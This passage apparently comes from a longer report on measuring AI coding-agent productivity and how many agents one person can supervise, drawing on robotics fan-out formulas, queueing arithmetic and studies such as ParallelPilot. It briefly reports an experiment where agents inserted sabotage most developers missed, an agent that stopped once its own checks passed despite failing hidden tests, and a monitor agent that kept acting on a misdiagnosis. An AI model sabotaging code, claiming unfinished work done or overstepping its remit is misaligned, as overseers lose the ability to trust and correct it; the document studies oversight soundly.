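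Microsoft's engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, and something else about the adopters may have changed at the same time. The engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% gain is on top of any gain from those earlier tools. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and acknowledge that this may have influenced their work.

A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't treat this as proof that agents caused the increase, because engineers may have had easier tasks in the weeks they used agents heavily.

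The largest company-wide increase comes from a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. Among the 564 with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests opened per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

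That ratio includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is 1.46 times. The size of the effect is uncertain because their different methods put the average between 14% and 42%, and the lower estimates don't clearly differ from zero.

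The gain also depended on the project. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so some of the added output was checked less thoroughly. He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper bound because the company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. By April 2026 it was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, but Carlini's two weeks still cost about 23 times that amount.

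Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) show in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* how much the choice of output measure matters. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when secret use of the same tools was less likely. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool in the study, including agents that work alone, made 180% more commits. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

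Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At an elasticity of 0, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. At a very high elasticity, code could replace the effort.) In their model, if both inputs initially matter equally at a stage, even an unlimited supply of code raises that stage's output by only about 26%. This would explain why someone can multiply her commits without shipping much more software.

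The study covers only public code and can't measure quality directly. The release figure leaves out most developers because the method requires at least one release in the weeks before adoption. The percentages are averages across people, so occasional programmers count as much as busy ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%.

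None of the three studies isolates the number of agents a developer ran at once. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted days of use, He and colleagues measured when developers adopted AI and how much code it wrote for them, and Demirer and colleagues recorded when developers first used each tool. A developer who ran one agent all day could look the same on these measures as one who ran ten agents for an hour. Some Microsoft engineers did report working on several things at once, so concurrency may account for part of their gain, but how much is unknown.

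The samples are still a better starting point than a published case for guessing how a new operator will do with AI. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the operator might expect a gain of between a quarter and a half in pull requests, and a rather smaller gain in finished software. The forecaster could then revise that guess if the project split unusually well into separate tasks or had unusually good tests.

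### Why a figure needs a model and a date

Carlini gave the compiler project to successive versions of the same model family. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, produced one that could compile Linux. An accurate case study of Opus 4.5 would have reported that a team of agents couldn't do this, and would have been out of date within months.

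Newer models can work longer without help. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the estimate is best read as a lower bound.

When an agent works longer without help, both its output and the attention it needs change. On the 16 hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues' single GPT-5.6 Sol agent worked for an average of 32 minutes. In all 17 of the runs that the researchers read by hand, it stopped right after one of its own checks passed, even though many hidden tests still failed. An operator would have had to notice this and send it back to work. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol worked for 67 minutes and passed 73.5% of the tests, compared with 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its operator could have left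 it alone for longer and perhaps looked after another agent in the meantime.

What an operator learns about one model may not help with the next. The instruction to explore the reference program first worked well on average with GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's average score. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to find. Because each mistake would then take more attention to catch, an operator might not be able to supervise more agents even though each agent fails less often.

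It isn't clear whether better models make parallel work more or less valuable. On the 16 hard tasks, the average gain from helpers fell from 8.8 points to 6.0 and then 2.8 over three generations of models. Lyu and colleagues suggest that newer agents check more of their own work and leave less for helpers to add. But on the 30 random ProgramBench tasks, the gain rose over the same three generations, from 1.2 points to 1.5 and then 4.7. One task accounts for 2.5 of those 4.7 points, so the rise may not mean much. Both sets of results suggest that a multiplier measured with one model can't be assumed to hold for the next.

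Even a large study can have trouble separating the effect of a better model from the effect of a more practiced user. A study by He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of three model releases, then repeated the analysis with a fake release in a month that had none. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. An operator comparing her own throughput in spring and autumn has the same problem and far less data, so she should at least report the model's name and the month with her figure.

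### What one case does allow a reader to conclude

A case study shows what was possible under its own conditions. Carlini's project shows that in early 2026, 16 agents running Opus 4.6 could spend two weeks and about $20,000 writing a compiler that can build Linux, when a skilled researcher gave them excellent tests and GCC as a reference. It doesn't show that 16 agents can write any program of 100,000 lines, or that all 16 were necessary.

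A case can also reveal problems that may arise in other projects with the same structure, such as the shared bug that held up work in Carlini's case. Before paying for more agents, an operator can check for that structure by listing the next ten tasks and counting how many could start without waiting for another to finish.

A throughput figure carries over best to the same operator's next few weeks, if she keeps the same model, project and standard of review. For anyone else, a report of a threefold gain is mainly a reason to run a trial. An engineer who randomly assigned each workday to one agent or several for a month would learn more about his own likely gain than he could from any published case.

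## How many agents one person can supervise

The engineer who runs that month-long trial will learn how many agents raise his output, but not how many he can supervise. He might merge more changes with each agent he adds, up to eight, while reading each change a little less carefully. To find out how many he can supervise, he first has to define what counts as supervising an agent.

Supervision capacity is the largest number of concurrent runs or programs that an operator can handle while meeting a stated standard of quality and error detection. For the same operator and agents, that number can vary greatly with the standard. She might manage twenty agents if the standard is only that none waits more than an hour for an answer, but she may not keep up with one if she has to read every line before merging it. *ParallelPilot* cites estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful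 code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Agents spend much of a run not writing code, for example while waiting for tests, but what an agent writes in ten minutes at 140 lines a minute would still take her at least 35 minutes to read.

Most people might be unable to supervise even one agent if the standard is strict enough. The same paper cites an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. If the standard is catching deliberate sabotage, most of those developers could not supervise even one agent under the conditions of that experiment. Reports that someone "runs ten agents" usually don't state a standard, so readers can't tell how many of the ten the person supervised.

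### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers have worked on a version of this problem for more than twenty years. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to the robot before she can leave it alone again. She can use these two times to estimate fan-out, the number of robots, or agents, she can keep usefully busy.

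Take an agent that works for 20 minutes on its own and then needs 5 minutes of attention. During those 20 minutes, the operator has time for 20 / 5 = 4 interactions with other agents. Adding the first agent gives five:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 20 / 5 + 1 = 5

Each agent needs 5 minutes out of every 25, or a fifth of her time, so five agents use all of it.

The answer depends heavily on what she does in those 5 minutes, which may be enough to answer a question and skim the change. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the fan-out is 20 / 15 + 1, or about 2.3, and she can keep only two agents fully busy. The formula can't determine whether 5 minutes is enough. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, describe fan-out as the number of robots one operator can handle while keeping performance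 acceptable, so someone has to decide what is acceptable before measuring the times. They also point out that the usual model assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next and is never distracted by false alarms.

Estimates for real and simulated robots vary too widely to establish a general human limit. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. By the formula, the robot that could plan took up about 43% of a person's time and the other about 60%. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's studies with simulated robots in *Fan-out* found diminishing returns after about eight robots. Olsen and Wood suspected that this plateau depended on the task, and the crowdsourcing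 researchers did find tasks without one.

Much higher figures are possible when robots seldom need help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measures how often a person had to step in while one robot practiced manipulating objects. On the easiest task for the operator, the robot needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds of practice. With those times, the formula gives a fan-out of about 119, though the paper makes no such claim. It estimates that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, and cautions that these averages don't limit how many robots might need help at once.

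### When several agents need attention at once

An agent that needs attention may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed. Mary Cummings and colleagues, who studied people directing several uncrewed aircraft, added this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits 5 minutes on average before the operator attends to it, the fan-out in the first example falls from 5 to 20 / (5 + 5) + 1 = 3. Part of the delay may come from losing track of the work. An operator who returns to a program after an hour on three others may need a few minutes to remember what she asked for and why. If that takes 3 minutes each time and there is no other delay, the fan-out is 20 / (5 + 3) + 1 = 3.5. This is one reason the limit is probably lower for separate programs than for runs on a single product.

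The time agents spend waiting in line is harder to include in the formula because it depends on the number of agents, which the formula is supposed to find. Queueing theory provides a way to calculate it. This example keeps the averages of 20 and 5 minutes but lets both times vary according to an exponential distribution. An agent that has worked for half an hour is then no more likely to need help in the next minute than one that has just started. Many runs will need help after a few minutes, and a few will go on for an hour.

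Let *k* be the number of agents that need attention, including the one the operator is dealing with. With five agents, 5 − *k* are still working, and each asks for help once every 20 minutes on average. The operator finishes an interaction every 5 minutes on average. In the long run, the number needing attention rises from *k* to *k* + 1 exactly as often as it falls back, so the probabilities are related as follows:

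P(*k* + 1) = P(*k*) × [(5 − *k*) / 20] ÷ [1 / 5] = P(*k*) × (5 − *k*) / 4

If the case where no agent needs her has a weight of 1, the weights for one to five agents needing her are 1.25, 1.25, 0.94, 0.47 and 0.12, and all six weights add up to 5.02. She is therefore free 1 / 5.02 = 20% of the time and busy the other 80%. She completes 12 interactions an hour while busy, so she completes 0.80 × 12 = 9.6 an hour overall. If the agents had taken perfect turns, as the simple formula assumes, she would have completed 12 an hour.

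With ten agents, 10 replaces 5 in the equation and the weights add up to 188.4. She is free only 0.5% of the time and completes 11.9 interactions an hour. The same calculation gives the other rows below:

| Agents | Interactions completed per hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 20% | none |
| 3 | 6.6 | 55% | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 8.3 | 69% | 4 minutes |
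| 5 | 9.6 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 11.9 | 99% | 25 minutes |
| 20 | 12.0 | almost 100% | 75 minutes |

Doubling the agents from five to ten increases completed interactions by only 24%. At ten, the average agent spends more time waiting for the operator than working. The operator could still truthfully report that she runs ten agents, and an observer would see her working without a break.

The table also gives waiting times for the corrected formula. With three agents, the wait is about 2.3 minutes and the formula's limit is 3.7 agents. With four, the wait is about 4 minutes and the limit is 3.2, so the corrected answer is three agents, not five. Maximizing output doesn't require a limit this low, because the operator is usually helping another agent while one waits. An operator who doesn't mind idle agents may reasonably choose five or six.

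Longer reviews make the waits much worse. If each review takes 15 minutes, she can complete at most four an hour, and with five agents the average wait is about 41 minutes. The easiest way to clear the queue is to go back to 5-minute reviews, which would more than double her output but lower her standard.

The model leaves out a good deal, including that interactions take longer when the operator is tired or has too much to remember, and that she can choose which agent to help first. But experiments support its basic prediction. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), people remotely helped automated vehicles that had stopped at road works, and the average wait for help grew as the number of requests rose. The wait also depended on the controls, and was shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory.

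Another way to shorten the line is to have agents ask for help less often. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) models robots that can decide not to join a line when it is too long. An operator can similarly tell coding agents to make a reasonable assumption instead of asking. This may be sensible for the wording of an error message, but if the choice is about who can see customer data, her fan-out rises because she no longer makes a decision she should make.

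### What a log can rule out

Logs seldom record what an operator looked at, but they can put an upper limit on how much time she had for it. The professor studied by Davis and colleagues made 18,662 commits in 12 weeks. If he worked ten hours on every one of those 84 days, he had

84 × 10 × 60 / 18,662 = 2.7 minutes

for each commit. That allows no time for writing instructions, building checks, meeting users or giving talks. Even 16-hour days would leave only 4.3 minutes. A 15-minute review of each commit would have taken 55 hours a day, so we can rule that out, and it is implausible that he reviewed every commit individually at all.

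Even if he had read many commits together as one larger change, reading each of the roughly 1.6 million lines in the finished repository once would have taken between 670 and 1,330 hours at 20 to 40 lines a minute. That estimate excludes every line the agents wrote and later replaced. He had 840 hours on the same assumption, which is consistent with his own account that he inspected almost none of the code.

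The calculation rules out only one explanation for the system's quality, that an expert read everything. His automatic checks may still have worked well enough to keep him in control of the work.

Steinberger's 6,600 commits in January leave about 2.8 minutes each over 31 ten-hour days, close to the professor's figure. But the same arithmetic does not always rule out individual review. Groth's agents merge 239 pull requests a week, which leaves 15 minutes each in a 60-hour week. He could just about have reviewed them all properly, but we would need a better record to know whether he did. The bound is most useful for testing a claim of individual review without relying on the operator's memory.

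### One person and a hundred vehicles

The best-known evidence that one person can direct a very large group comes from a program of field exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. At army training sites, a single "swarm commander" directed more than 100 ground and air vehicles in realistic missions. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues, who reported on the final exercise in 2023, estimated the commander's workload from five components, including visual and cognitive load. The estimate often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

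This result shows that one person can direct more than a handful of machines. The commander gave tasks to groups of the 100 vehicles, and software handled most of each vehicle's movement. In the terms used for coding agents, 100 is closer to a count of helpers than to a count of jobs that need separate decisions. Similarly, Sumner could correct dozens of agents with one instruction when he ported Bun.

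The techniques for directing a group of vehicles probably also work for coding agents. An operator can send the same instruction to many runs and see on a display which have stopped, as she would with vehicles on a map. Judging the results is harder with agents. A vehicle that fails to reach a building is visibly in the wrong place, but an agent that misunderstands a payroll rule can finish on time, pass its tests and report success. The operator will discover the mistake only if someone examines the work or its effects.

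The workload measure doesn't carry over as a measure of capacity either. High workload can be a sign that an operator is about to miss something, but low workload is as ambiguous as a low count of interventions, because an operator who approves every change without opening it will also have a low workload.

### What a better control panel changed

*ParallelPilot* is the closest thing so far to an experiment on supervising several coding agents. Its researchers, most of them at Microsoft, first interviewed 14 people at their own research organization who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Most ran two to four sessions, and eight of the 14 usually ran three. The most each person had ever run on their own machine ranged from three to eight, though one had also sent small issues to 20 cloud sessions. These numbers are far below those in the headline cases, even though the researchers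 had looked for experienced users.

Participants said they started extra sessions mainly to fill time spent waiting for an agent. All 14 said this strained their attention. One couldn't remember what they had told the agent in another window, and another found that agents working on overlapping code created later work that took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. Participants were most likely to miss errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that needed a quick response, so an agent could be left waiting for an answer.

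The researchers then built a control panel for this problem. It finds tasks that depend on each other or touch the same files, and proposes which to run in parallel. It keeps a summary of each session, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

For the experiment, 16 other developers each worked on two small applications, one with the panel and one without. Each application came with six tickets (written requests for changes) and a 20-minute limit. Without the panel, participants could still open several sessions of the same coding assistant. The researchers balanced the order of the applications and conditions, so neither practice nor an easier application should explain the difference.

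| Average per participant | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they expected to supervise comfortably in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed them (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

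Throughput rose by 63%, and participants used about one more agent at their peak. The true gain in throughput might be larger, since 14 of the 16 participants finished all six tickets with the panel and had nothing left to do. The improvements in control and redirection were small enough to be due to chance. With so few participants, this isn't good evidence that the panel had no effect on control. The reported p-value of 0.414 implies a 95% interval from about 0.6 points worse to 1.3 points better on the seven-point scale.

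The panel probably shortened the waiting time in the corrected formula, because participants could see at a glance which agent needed them and spent less effort remembering what each was doing. There is less reason to think it shortened the time a proper review takes. When the researchers asked which condition made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose the panel and three chose working without it.

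Some participants thought the panel made them less attentive to the code. One reported being "less likely to ask follow-up questions in the terminal and deeply inspect", and another reported not thinking as hard. Checking each session by hand had been tedious, but it had also kept them familiar with the work. With the panel, an operator may notice sooner that an agent needs help but, being less familiar with the work, take longer to figure out what help it needs.

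The paper uses "supervision capacity" to mean both the number of agents people used and the number they expected to handle comfortably. These are reasonable measures of how many agents people are willing to run, but they don't measure how many someone can supervise to a given standard. Participants didn't have to review or merge any code, and the researchers didn't measure how many of the agents' errors participants caught. They checked only that completed tickets corresponded to real changes in the code.

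The experiment also varied the interface and let participants choose how many agents to run, so it can't show how the quality of supervision changes when the same person goes from two agents to three or from three to ten. A future experiment could test this by assigning the number of agents at random. Of the 16 participants, 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced with parallel agents. The twenty-minute sessions could show the benefit of a dashboard, but they were much too short to show how a month of relying on one affects an operator's knowledge of the code.

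### How developers supervise in practice

Supervision involves more than reading finished code, so a model with one kind of interaction is too simple. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before giving an agent a task, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing what it produced. The first two can reduce the time spent on the others. An operator who spends ten minutes agreeing on a plan may save twenty minutes of correcting the result, but a log that counts only interventions would not show that the planning saved time.

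The developers also took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This is often sensible, because avoiding a broken button on an internal page isn't worth an hour of checking. It becomes a problem when an operator reports how many agents she supervises without mentioning the shortcuts that made the number possible.

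For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 developers work rather than relying only on what they remembered. Each developer spent about 40 minutes on a task from an ongoing project, thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. The researchers started from an older theory of how people supervise machines such as autopilots and revised it to fit their findings. The revised theory has seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable instructions.

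The waiting stage makes parallel work possible because an operator can attend to another agent during it. The other stages determine how much time is free. When Park and colleagues applied their framework to Reddit discussions among developers, they found people trying to save attention by planning more carefully, turning repeated corrections into standing instructions, and having other agents do some of the supervision. The standing instructions are a small-scale version of the professor's strategy of handling each type of failure only once.

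Neither study estimates how many agents a person can supervise. Both recruited experienced users, and neither compared the same developer with different numbers of agents. They are more useful for deciding which parts of a developer's work to time. For example, a fan-out estimate that leaves out planning time will be too high for anyone who plans carefully.

An operator's capacity to supervise agents may also fall as she uses them. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that putting a person in charge doesn't ensure reliable oversight. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more an industrial machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to take over.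 The paper applies this argument to AI agents.

The argument is plausible, and it fits Willison's exhaustion by 11 AM and participants' remarks about the control panel. But much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing, and it doesn't show how quickly a programmer's judgment would decline. Operators also learn from experience which mistakes their agents often make, which could raise their capacity. Even so, an operator's capacity when rested on a Monday morning may not be the same on Friday or six months later.

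### When agents check other agents

The operator might get around all these limits by having agents do the checking. One agent can write the code, another can review it, and a third can watch for failures in the running system. If the operator sees only the cases the agents can't settle, the time she needs per agent might fall from 15 minutes to one. With 20 minutes of neglect time, her fan-out would then be 21.

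How many agents one person can supervise depends on how much of their work she reviews. Suppose an operator's agents produce 40 changes a week, and eight of them contain a serious defect. Reviewing every change for 15 minutes takes her ten hours. She then adds a reviewing agent, which flags six of the eight defective changes and eight good ones. If she reviews only those 14, she needs three and a half hours, but she merges the other 26 unread, including two that are defective.

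If her standard allows two serious defects in 40 changes, the reviewing agent has nearly tripled the amount of work she can handle. If it allows none, she still has to check the other 26 changes, and the agent has saved her little or nothing. She can't tell which case she is in unless she knows how many defects the agent misses. Her week will feel equally easy either way, so without that number she may not learn about the missed defects until users report them.

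Adding reviewers helps most when they miss different defects. If two reviewers each miss a quarter of defects and their misses are unrelated, about 6% of defects get past both. If they miss the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing. Reviewers built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may well miss the same defects as each other.

In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Lindsey Ferris and Sierra Bonilla describe what can go wrong. They studied the healthcare platform whose operator had no formal software training, interviewing her twice and comparing her account with six months of decision logs, audit reports and incident records. She approved each plan before a coding agent carried it out. Tests and a separate reviewing agent then checked the change, and she tried it on a private copy of the site before deciding whether to release it. She could also order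 wider audits by agents that hadn't seen the earlier conversations, and ask models from several companies about hard decisions, with each answering without seeing the others' replies.

She had agents deliberately recreate known failures to confirm that her tests would catch them. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside lists of security concerns that she hadn't used when building the checks, and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. That is good coverage for someone without training, though it doesn't show how well each check worked.

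Several of the checks still failed in ways that made things look better than they were. Some backup monitors confirmed only that steps in the backup process had happened, which was easier to observe than whether a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without producing an error. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so if ten of 100 checks never started and the other 90 passed, it would show a pass rate of 100%.

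The failure that most disrupted the platform came from a monitor that mistook legitimate long-running work for a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it. An operator reading the change herself might have made the same mistake once, but the monitor had permission to keep acting on it.

The operator could check visible features, such as a page or a scheduling form, by using them. The clearest failures were in things she could see only through software, such as backups and whether an audit had finished. She most needed other agents' help with this kind of work, but it was also where she was least able to judge that help.

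Her lack of training may explain some of this, and the study covers only one operator and one platform. But training wouldn't remove the problem. Weber and colleagues found that checks went unused or tested the wrong behavior even though their developer was well placed to judge the results. Experts can still recognize more of these failures once they see them.

An operator can supervise more agents if she delegates checking and can rely on the results without redoing the work. She needs to know that the check tests the result she cares about, that it ran, and roughly how often it misses a defect. An ordinary program is easier to trust on these points than an agent, so the professor probably gained more capacity by replacing his auditing agents with programs than he would have by adding more auditors. The check should also save the operator more time than she spends maintaining it and handling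 false alarms.

If she stops reviewing because a check exists, without knowing what it catches, her load is hidden but not reduced. Her interaction time falls, so the fan-out formula gives a larger number, but users still have to find the remaining defects, or she does later. The lost backup takes none of her attention until she needs it. A lead agent can also hide the load by condensing the work of twenty helpers into one report. She has only that report to read, but she still has to find out whether it is true.

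## How supervision capacity could be tested

An operator can't list the mistakes she missed, so a researcher who wants to measure her supervision capacity has to hide known mistakes in the agents' work, change the number of agents, and count how many of the mistakes she catches each time. None of the studies described so far did this, not even *ParallelPilot*.

### Standards, tasks and attention

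The researcher should write down the quality standard before the study starts. It might require the operator to catch at least 85% of serious defects before merging and to answer every agent within an hour. A standard chosen afterwards could be one the operator had already met, and her measured capacity would then be however many agents she happened to run. Writing a standard takes little effort, apart from some argument about which defects are serious.

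The researcher should also decide how many agents run each day. If the operator chose the number, she would probably run six when the work was easy and she had slept well, and six agents might then look as safe as two. Even with six assigned, she may let some sit idle on a hard day. The researcher should record this but compare days by the number assigned, because comparing them by the number used would bring the same bias back. This design burdens the operator, who will produce less than she could have on some days and run more agents than she thinks wise on others.

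Differences between tasks can easily be larger than any effect of running several agents at once. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did short Python tasks with a single coding agent. They fixed 28 of 71 defects in the agent's code that the supplied checks had missed, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If the hard tasks happened to fall on six-agent days, an operator would look overloaded even if the number of agents made no difference. Pairing tasks of similar size and difficulty, then randomly assigning one from each pair to each kind of day, makes this less likely. Pairing takes time, and some real tasks have no good match.

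The operator might also catch as many defects with six agents as with two if she works until midnight. To avoid mistaking longer hours for greater capacity, the researcher has to fix the length of the working day or log her attention. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) counts ten-minute windows that contain a typed message. This method takes little effort but misses time spent reading, which matters because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had spent about 62% of the task without typing when they fixed a hidden defect, compared with about 43% when they missed it. Logging which changes the operator has open, and for how long, would be better but more intrusive.

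Hours don't measure strain either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. The operator could rate each day's effort in a minute, and the ratings might show that she met the standard at a pace she couldn't sustain.

### Planted defects

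Even a detailed error log can't replace planted defects, because it omits errors that nobody caught. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced recorded corrections in three experiments to whoever had introduced, caught and fixed each error. The human caught 12% of the agents' recorded errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These percentages show how the human and the agents divided the catching, but not what share of all errors they caught.

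A researcher who plants defects knows how many there are to find. A good planted defect looks like an ordinary mistake. In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, code that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The participants' confidence ratings were a poor substitute for this measure. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect. Counting their checks would also have been misleading. They did at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they did only generic ones, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it.

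People check more carefully once they suspect a trap. After the first three tasks, participants saw their results, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Practice may explain some of the rise, but one participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap". An operator in a longer study has to consent to planted defects, so she will know about them. The researcher can keep their number and timing secret and withhold the operator's scores until the end, but she will probably still catch a larger share of defects than she would in ordinary work.

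Planting defects is also the most laborious part of the design. Three a day for 40 days is 120 defects, and if each takes 20 minutes to write, someone other than the operator has to spend 40 hours writing them. That person must also keep a list of the defects and remove any the operator misses before the software reaches users.

### Planted errors in a single-user study

Operators may find planted errors easier to catch than real ones. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) could compare the two in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, a six-week study of a personal repository for job applications, language study and administrative deadlines. Three AI tools edited the repository daily, and an agent audited its documentation once a month for outdated statements.

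To test the audit, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi made a copy of the repository that contained 47 known stale statements, planted 20 more errors, and hid the changes from Git so that the agents couldn't simply list the edited files. Three Claude models each ran the audit three times:

| Model | Real errors found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

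The audits found every mismatched schedule that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had planted but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script did. Unlike many real errors, a mismatch between two files is easy to plant and to see. Even the 50% figure may be too high, because an earlier audit by a language model had identified 22 of the 47 real errors on the list, and the new audits found nine more that weren't on it.

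If a person's results followed the same pattern, someone who caught 80% of planted defects might catch 50% of real ones. The score would still be useful for comparing how well a person supervises two agents and six, provided the researcher plants the same kinds of defect in both conditions. The comparison could mislead if the planted defects are obvious and extra agents mainly make the person miss subtle ones. The best source of planted defects is probably the project's own history of real ones.

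Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also had a second language model re-code 117 recorded agent failures without seeing the first model's labels. The two agreed on the type of fix for 92% and on the category of failure for 73%. But the second model worked from summaries written by the first, so it had no access to anything the summaries left out. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, who had also designed the system, written most of the fixes and approved the list of real errors, then settled all 49 disagreements. An outside coder working from the original records would have been a stronger check.

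The planted errors tested an automatic audit, so the study doesn't measure how well Hassanzadeh Aliabadi supervised the agents. But it shows that one person without a laboratory can build an answer key, plant errors and publish the checker's score.

### Blinded review, follow-up and a fixed plan

An operator could catch every planted defect and still merge clumsy code that solves the wrong problem, so someone else needs to grade a random sample of her merged changes without knowing how many agents were running. The operator might grade her own work too kindly, and a reviewer who knew the number of agents might see hurried work on six-agent days because they expected it. The researcher first has to remove dates, branch names and other clues to that number. Grading four changes a day for 40 days, at 15 minutes each, takes another 40 hours.

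Some defects appear only after users have had the software for a while, so a study without follow-up could miss them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi marked 53 failures as unknown because the study ended less than seven days after they were fixed, too soon to tell whether they would come back. The researcher should follow every change for the same period, perhaps 60 days, and search equally hard for defects under each condition. Search effort can greatly affect how many are found. Of the 48 documentation failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's record, 35 came from a single day of audits.

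The researcher also needs a written analysis plan. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers tested on themselves whether a short night raises blood glucose. Only one collected enough data. The analysis based on their initial assumptions suggested a small rise, with a p-value of 0.023. After they adjusted the model, the p-value was 0.66. The adjusted model may well be better, but researchers who see both results before choosing between them can easily pick the one they hoped for.

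A plan for the operator's study would specify the main outcome, the statistical test, and how to treat days lost to illness or an outage. Writing the plan and registering it publicly takes perhaps a day, and few other parts of the design are as useful for so little work.

### Experiments on one person

Researchers in medicine and psychology have long used single-case experiments, in which they measure one person repeatedly under different conditions. The simplest version has a baseline phase, A, followed by an intervention phase, B. Groth's before-and-after commit record has this AB form, so anything else that changed around the same time could explain its result.

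In a reversal (ABAB) design, researchers introduce an intervention, withdraw it and then restore it. Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, give the example of a woman with a brain injury whose therapists measured her task performance 24 times. Her average was 30% under standard therapy, 64% under a new approach, 54% when they withdrew it, and 86% when they restored it. Coincidence is unlikely to explain scores that rise and fall with the intervention.

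But her score fell only to 54%, rather than back to 30%. She may have kept some of what she had learned or been recovering anyway. Testing an operator this way would have the same problem, because after two weeks with six agents she would know the code and the agents' habits better, so her next two weeks with two agents wouldn't be a fresh baseline.

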